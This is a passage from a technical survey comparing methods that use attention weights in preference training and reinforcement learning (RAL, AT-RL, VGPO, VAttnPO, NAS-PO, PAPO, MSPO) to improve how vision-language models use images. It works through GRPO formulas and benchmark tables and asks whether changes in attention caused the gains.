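| Llama 3 8B, full benchmark | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, reasoning | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, full benchmark | 61.3 | 61.5 |

PINE was clearly better at judging reasoning but barely better overall, so it must have done slightly worse in some other categories. It took about twice as long as ordinary judging, the same as running both orders. Averaging over both orders also works with closed models and shows when a verdict depends on the order, which PINE's single verdict does not. Averaging is therefore more practical for most comparisons of two responses.

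Changing the model's attention becomes more attractive with more candidates, because five responses have 120 possible orders. But judging them in a few random orders may be enough, and PINE also slows down as inputs are added. In a test with 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as ordinary inference, although Wang and colleagues hadn't optimized their code.

Later methods try to simplify the approach. *RoToR* (2025) argues that models handle position patterns poorly if they didn't see them in training, and that PINE makes this worse by ordering the candidates separately for each query. RoToR instead uses one shared ordering. *Set-LLM* (2025) trains the model with an attention mask and position encoding that ignore the order of the candidates. This guarantees the same output for every order without slowing the model down, but developers would have to fine-tune the judge to use it.

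## Can preference training and reinforcement learning rebalance attention?

When a rule can check an answer, developers don't need a reward model or an AI judge, so they avoid those models' biases. But checking only the final answer doesn't show whether a vision-language model used the image or guessed from the text. Researchers have therefore added information about image use to reinforcement learning, often from the model's own attention weights. On questions about images, open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters typically score 2 to 5 percentage points higher with these methods than with ordinary training. None of the studies below shows that a change in attention caused the improvement.

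### The same credit for every token

GRPO samples a group of responses to one question, gives each a reward r, and calculates its advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question about a chart eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers were right or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

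Training then makes the tokens of correct responses more probable and those of wrong responses less probable. For each token, GRPO divides its current probability by its probability when the model sampled the response, and maximizes

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. The ratio starts at 1. Clipping keeps it within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the model.

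GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a correct response reads "The tallest bar stands at 40, so the answer is 40", the word "so" gets as much credit as the first "40", although only the number has to be read from the chart. If the model guesses 40 from the wording of the question, the response also gets +1.73. If the model reads the chart correctly but then makes an arithmetic mistake, every token gets −0.58, including the correct reading. GRPO can still improve a model's use of images, because reading a chart should produce more correct answers than guessing, but the objective has no term for whether the model looks at the image or where it looks.

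### Training the attention itself

Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, added attention to the training objective. For each generated token, their method (RAL) takes the last layer's attention weights on all earlier tokens, averages them over the heads and rescales them to sum to 1. It compares the resulting distribution p with p_old, the distribution from when the model sampled the response:

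attention loss = advantage × JSD(p, p_old)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions with no overlap. Training minimizes this loss alongside GRPO's. It moves attention towards its pattern in successful responses, which have a positive advantage, and away from its pattern in failed ones, which have a negative advantage.

Li and colleagues describe this as optimizing where the model attends instead of what it generates. The formula does less than that suggests. The derivative of the divergence with respect to the weight on token i is

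½ ln(2pᵢ / (pᵢ + p_oldᵢ))

At the first update after sampling, p equals p_old apart from small numerical differences, so the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the attention loss changes essentially nothing. GRPO's own loss can still change the model, because at a ratio of 1 its gradient is the advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability, which usually isn't zero. GRPO therefore has to change the attention first, and RAL can only have an effect in later updates on the same responses. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of updates per batch, and if there were only one, the attention loss would do essentially nothing.

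In the invented example below, a token's attention was 0.30 on the image and 0.70 on the text when the model sampled it. For simplicity, the image and the text each count as one token.

| Image's share now | JSD | Gradient for the image's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | 0.0055 | 0.026 |

If the response was correct, RAL pulls the share from 0.40 back towards 0.30, even if more attention to the image would have been better. If the response was wrong, RAL pushes the share above 0.40, or below 0.20 if GRPO had first lowered it to 0.20. The attention loss counteracts changes in attention for correct responses and amplifies them for wrong ones, whether attention moved towards the image or the text.

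### What RAL gained

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 165,000 examples with written reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on 51,200 questions with eight responses each. They kept the vision encoder frozen, so the gains must come from how the language model uses the image. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | Original model | GRPO | RAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in large pictures) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
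| ChartQA | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| VizWiz (photographs by blind people) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| NExT-QA (video) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| LongVideoBench | 57.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| Video-MMMU | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

RAL beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and on six of seven video benchmarks. The paper's text reports gains of 5.8 points on V* and 2.8 on ChartQA, but its tables show 4.7 for both. V* has only 191 questions, so a 4.7-point gain means nine more correct answers.

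GRPO is a weak baseline here because it made the model worse on most image benchmarks. On the seven scored as percentages, the original model averages 63.0, GRPO 61.7 and RAL 64.7. More than 40% of RAL's advantage over GRPO therefore comes from avoiding this drop, as one would expect from a term that resists changes in attention. However, the fine-tuning stage may have caused some of the drop, and the tables have no scores for the model after that stage alone.

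RAL's lead on V* grew from 1.6 to 6.3 points when the maximum number of tokens per image rose from 512 to 2,048. This could mean that RAL helps a model find relevant details among many patches, but the lead could also have grown because GRPO hurt performance more at high resolution.

Li and colleagues also trained a version called RAL-zero without written reasoning in either training stage. It beat ordinary GRPO on five of the seven video benchmarks and scored 76.2 on NExT-QA, the best result of any version. They take this as evidence that training attention helps by itself. But they compared RAL-zero with a GRPO model that did reason, and long reasoning can draw attention away from the image. A GRPO model trained without reasoning might have improved too.

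### Copying a larger model's attention

The same paper also trains a small model to imitate the attention of a larger one. The 7-billion-parameter model writes a response, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL processes the same text, and training reduces the divergence between their last-layer attention at every generated token. This loss has no advantage term and gives the small model's attention a definite target. It also avoids the zero-gradient problem, because the two models attend differently from the start and the loss therefore has an effect from the first update.

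Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary distillation, which matches only the output probabilities. Adding attention raised scores on V* from 68.1 to 72.3, NExT-QA from 70.9 to 75.3 and ChartQA from 81.7 to 83.6, slightly below the original model's 84.0. Of the 15 benchmark scores, only CVBench's fell, by 0.3 points. The larger model's attention therefore seems to contain something useful that its outputs don't. As with Zang's interaction distillation, a run with shuffled attention maps would show whether the content of the maps matters.

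### More credit for tokens that attend to the image

Other methods use attention to decide how much of the advantage each token receives, rather than putting it in the loss. They treat the attention weights as constants, so no gradient from the credit calculation acts on them directly.

Jiao and colleagues developed one such method, AT-RL. It divides an estimate of position bias out of each generated token's attention to the image, then adds up what remains. It groups tokens with similar attention patterns into clusters and multiplies the response's advantage for each token by its cluster's share of all attention to the image. If a response has an advantage of 1.73 and three clusters with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, their tokens receive advantages of 1.04, 0.52 and 0.17.

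AT-RL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on five sets of maths questions to 50.5, from 47.3 with GRPO. On one set, MathVerse, Jiao and colleagues also tested random and reversed weights, which should not work. The model scored 38.1 with random weights and 36.8 with reversed weights, compared with 41.5 with GRPO and 45.3 with AT-RL, so the choice of tokens evidently matters.

Raw attention would have been a poor guide for assigning credit, though. Without clustering, the MathVerse score was only 42.4. A method that assigns credit by attention also inherits the attention's biases. In the 3-billion-parameter model, AT-RL scored 34.2 without the correction for position bias, below GRPO's 35.1, and 37.5 with it.

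The role of the favoured tokens is less clear. Jiao and colleagues call them perceptual anchors and report that about 15% of tokens are anchors, but this share follows from setting the threshold at the top 15%. The words with the most attention to the image include "calculate", "given" and "assume", which have little to do with describing a picture.

*Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced VGPO, which locates visual tokens by the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state and the average hidden state of the image tokens, without using attention weights. It gives an additional boost to high-scoring tokens in the second half of a response, to counter the usual decline in attention to the image. VGPO then scales the advantage twice, once for each token relative to the rest of its response and once for the whole response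 relative to its group.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 65.3 over ten benchmarks when trained with VGPO, compared with 62.2 for DAPO, the GRPO variant that VGPO builds on. Applying the boost to the whole response instead of its second half lowered the average to 53.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that an early boost distracts the model from reading the question. More emphasis on the image can therefore do considerable harm in training, as it can during generation.

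### What to do with wrong answers

Multiplying the advantage strengthens the training update on tokens that attend to the image, whether the update encourages or discourages them, so it does not in itself reward attention to the image. In a wrong response, AT-RL and VGPO discourage those tokens more than the others. Jiao and colleagues argue that this is justified because errors in reading the image are most likely to occur at those tokens, but the mistake may also lie in the later reasoning.

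Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, add a correction to the advantage instead of multiplying it. They first feed the model the correct answer and record how its attention is spread over the image patches. This gives a reference for where a model that knows the answer looks. Each token of a sampled response then gets a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − JSD(token's attention, reference) / ln 2

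VAttnPO subtracts the response's average similarity, gives later tokens more weight, and rescales the corrections to sum to zero, so the response's average advantage stays the same. The invented example below has four tokens and leaves out the position weights.

| Similarity | Correction | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.2 | 1.93 | −0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
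| 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.63 | −0.68 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.63 | −0.68 |

A token that attends to the right patches gets more credit in a correct response and less blame in a wrong one. With AT-RL, by contrast, if that token's cluster held the largest share of the attention to the image, the token would get more blame in a wrong response than tokens in other clusters.

Zheng and colleagues first checked whether such attention is related to the model's answers, using 1,429 responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. Attention in wrong responses was further from the reference than in correct ones, and this difference nearly vanished when they shuffled the reference's patches. They also blocked later tokens from attending to the generated tokens that had attended most to the reference region. This lowered the probability of the model's original answer more than blocking attention to other tokens at similar positions in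 the response.

After training, the model averaged 73.5 on six image benchmarks, compared with 71.0 for GRPO. The controls are the most thorough in this group of studies.

| Source of the correction | Average |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 70.97 |
| Attention given the correct answer | 73.50 |
| Attention given a wrong answer | 68.92 |
| Correct answer, image patches shuffled | 70.46 |
| Correct answer, corrections moved to random tokens | 70.86 |
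| Token position only | 70.84 |

The gain requires the right reference, patches and tokens, so uneven credit alone can't explain it. But it also depends on small details of the method. Without the rescaling that makes the corrections sum to zero, the average was 70.84, slightly below GRPO. The gains in two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, were only 0.9 and 0.6 points.

### Combining credit with an attention loss

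*NAS-PO* (An, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention in both ways. It splits attention into the total share that a token gives to the image and the distribution of that share over the patches. If a token gives 0.20 of its attention to the image and 0.05 to one patch, the total share is 0.20 and the patch's portion of it is 0.25. Their product is the original weight of 0.05.

NAS-PO first multiplies each response's advantage by a factor that averages about 1 and is larger for responses in which the model attends more to the image. It then adds an attention loss like RAL's, but only for responses with positive advantages. An and colleagues leave out the failures because one can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model attended to the wrong place or reasoned badly afterwards.

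| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.5 |
| With scaled credit | 66.6 |
| With the attention loss | 67.3 |
| With both | 68.0 |

The attention loss gave the larger gain, which is surprising because its gradient is also zero when the old and new distributions are equal. Since it applies only to successful responses, it can only keep attention close to its earlier pattern. Its gain of almost 4 points may therefore come from more stable training rather than from better-placed attention. Applying a penalty of similar size to changes in another part of the network would help distinguish these explanations.

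NAS-PO also worked in the 32-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 74.7, compared with 69.6 for GRPO. The comparisons with untrained models are less informative because the reported baselines differ widely. An and colleagues give Qwen3-VL-32B a score of 37.6 on MathVerse before training, while Wang and colleagues report 71.5 for what appears to be the same model. Differences in answer format or length limit could explain the gap, and much of GRPO's apparent improvement may come from learning the expected format.

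### Measuring image use without attention

PAPO, from *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), tests whether the image affects the output. It runs the model on the original image and on a masked copy, and adds a term to the objective that favours a large divergence between the two sets of predictions. If "40" has a probability of 0.80 with the original chart and 0.10 with the masked copy, the divergence is 1.36, treating all other words as one alternative. If "the" has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.94, the divergence is about 0.001.

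This measures use of the image more directly than attention does, but requires another pass through the model. A model could increase the difference by making worse predictions for masked images instead of better ones for complete images. An and colleagues object that a change in output doesn't identify which visual evidence the model relied on.

PAPO has shown little or no improvement over GRPO when developers of competing methods retrained it. It scored 63.9 against GRPO's 63.5 in An and colleagues' tests. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (Cho, Park and Park, 2026), it scored 35.5 against 35.2 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 41.1 against 42.0 with a 7-billion-parameter one. These researchers had little incentive to tune PAPO carefully, so the results may understate what it can do.

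Cho and colleagues locate the problem in a different part of the model. GRPO normally applies the same advantage to the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. If the encoder captures a diagram correctly but the language model makes an algebra mistake, training penalizes both. Their method, module-specific policy optimization (MSPO), assigns the encoder a separate advantage.

That advantage comes from a checklist of simple questions about each picture, such as "What length is marked on AB?" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna helped to build the checklist. The encoder's reward is positive if the model answers more than 70% of the checklist correctly and negative otherwise. Its size depends on how strong the evidence is that the model's true accuracy is above or below 70%. On a four-question checklist, four correct answers give a reward of +0.66, three give +0.06 and two give −0.67. MSPO compares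 these rewards within a group, as GRPO does, and uses the result to update only the encoder. The projector and language model continue to learn from the final answer.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 37.2 on seven reasoning benchmarks when trained with MSPO, compared with 35.2 with GRPO. The average for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 42.0 to 44.0. The gain depended on keeping the signals separate. When Cho and colleagues used both the checklists and the final answers to train all parts of the smaller model, its average fell to 34.0. On unseen problems, the model trained with MSPO answered 7,084 checklist questions correctly, only 175 more than with PAPO, so better perception may not explain the whole gain.

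RAL freezes the encoder and trains where the language model attends, while MSPO trains the encoder separately and leaves attention to the usual objective. Both improve on GRPO by similar amounts, so we can't tell from a higher score whether attention was the original problem.

### Preference pairs from blocked attention

Preference training can use attention in another way, by producing the bad examples. For each pair of preferred and rejected responses, DPO minimizes

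loss = −ln σ(β × (change for preferred − change for rejected))

Each change is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training, and β sets the strength. For a prompt with several images, a developer can generate the rejected response while blocking attention between the images. The second image's tokens then can't draw on the first image, so the model is more likely to confuse the two or miss a difference between them. The preferred response is either an answer generated with normal attention or a known correct answer.

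Such pairs have an advantage over pairs built from errors that another model invents, because they contain mistakes that this model makes when it fails to combine the images. But DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of the two texts, so it doesn't target any particular attention weight, and the model may instead learn to avoid typical wording from the rejected answers. If blocking attention doesn't change the answer, the model learns nothing about the images from the pair. Training on preference pairs aimed at modality bias can also lower overall accuracy, as NaPO did in the EgoArgus study.

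### Comparing the gains

The table compares each method with its closest baseline. The averages cover different benchmarks, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Role of attention | Model | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAL | Part of the loss | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, 61.7 | 64.7 |
| NAS-PO | Part of the loss, and credit per response | Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO, 63.5 | 68.0 |
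| AT-RL | Credit per group of tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, 47.3 | 50.5 |
| VAttnPO | Credit per token | Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO, 71.0 | 73.5 |
| VGPO | None (uses hidden states) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO, 62.2 | 65.3 |
| MSPO | None (uses checklists) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO, 42.0 | 44.0 |
| PAPO, retrained by An and colleagues | None (uses masked images) | Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO, 63.5 | 63.9 |

Methods that use attention have somewhat larger gains on average, but the differences are too small to rank the methods across such different tests. Results for the same baseline also vary between studies. VPPO, a relative of PAPO that concentrates training on tokens sensitive to the image, beat GRPO by 2.6 points in An and colleagues' tests and by 0.03 points in Cho and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model.

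### Did the change in attention cause the improvement?

To establish this, a study would first have to show that attention changed more than it does under ordinary reinforcement learning. The main results for RAL and VAttnPO include accuracy but no measurement of attention after training. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended more to the image throughout its responses after VGPO. However, they compared the model before and after training, so DAPO alone might have produced part of the increase. VGPO also calculates credit from hidden states, so attention to the image can rise even though training doesn't use it to calculate credit.

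The study would then have to undo the change, for example by running the trained model with the attention weights that a GRPO model produces on the same text and leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged. If the gain disappeared, the new attention would be necessary for it. None of these papers reports such a test. The shuffled references in VAttnPO come closest, but they show only that attention is useful for assigning credit. They don't show that the trained model answers better because it attends differently, since a method could use attention to find the important tokens and then improve the model mainly through its feed-forward blocks.

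### Looking without using the image

A model could also learn to attend to the image without using it. Attention weights can rise while the value vectors shrink, leaving the heads' output almost unchanged. The extra attention can also go to visual sinks, which are background patches that contribute little. RAL and NAS-PO average attention across the heads of the last layer, so they can't distinguish a head that retrieves visual details from one that has no effect on the answer.

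The risk depends on what training rewards. RAL doesn't favor attention to the image, so it gives the model little incentive to attend to the image without using it. NAS-PO's scaled credit does create this incentive, because if two responses guess the correct answer from the text, the one with more attention to the image gets more credit. An and colleagues don't let the scaled credit strengthen the attention loss, because responses with high attention to the image would then benefit twice, which could inflate attention whether or not it was relevant. Methods that reweight individual tokens may instead make the model write more of the words that happen to coincide with high attention to the image.

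An and colleagues tested whether their model's answers depended on the image patches it attended to. They removed the 15% of patches with the most attention and counted how often the answer changed, then did the same with the 15% that had the least. The difference between the two rates was 0.31 for NAS-PO and 0.13 for GRPO, so after NAS-PO training the answers depended much more on high-attention patches than on low-attention ones. Removing a patch affects every layer, though, so the test can't show that the information reached the answer through the last-layer attention that NAS-PO trains.
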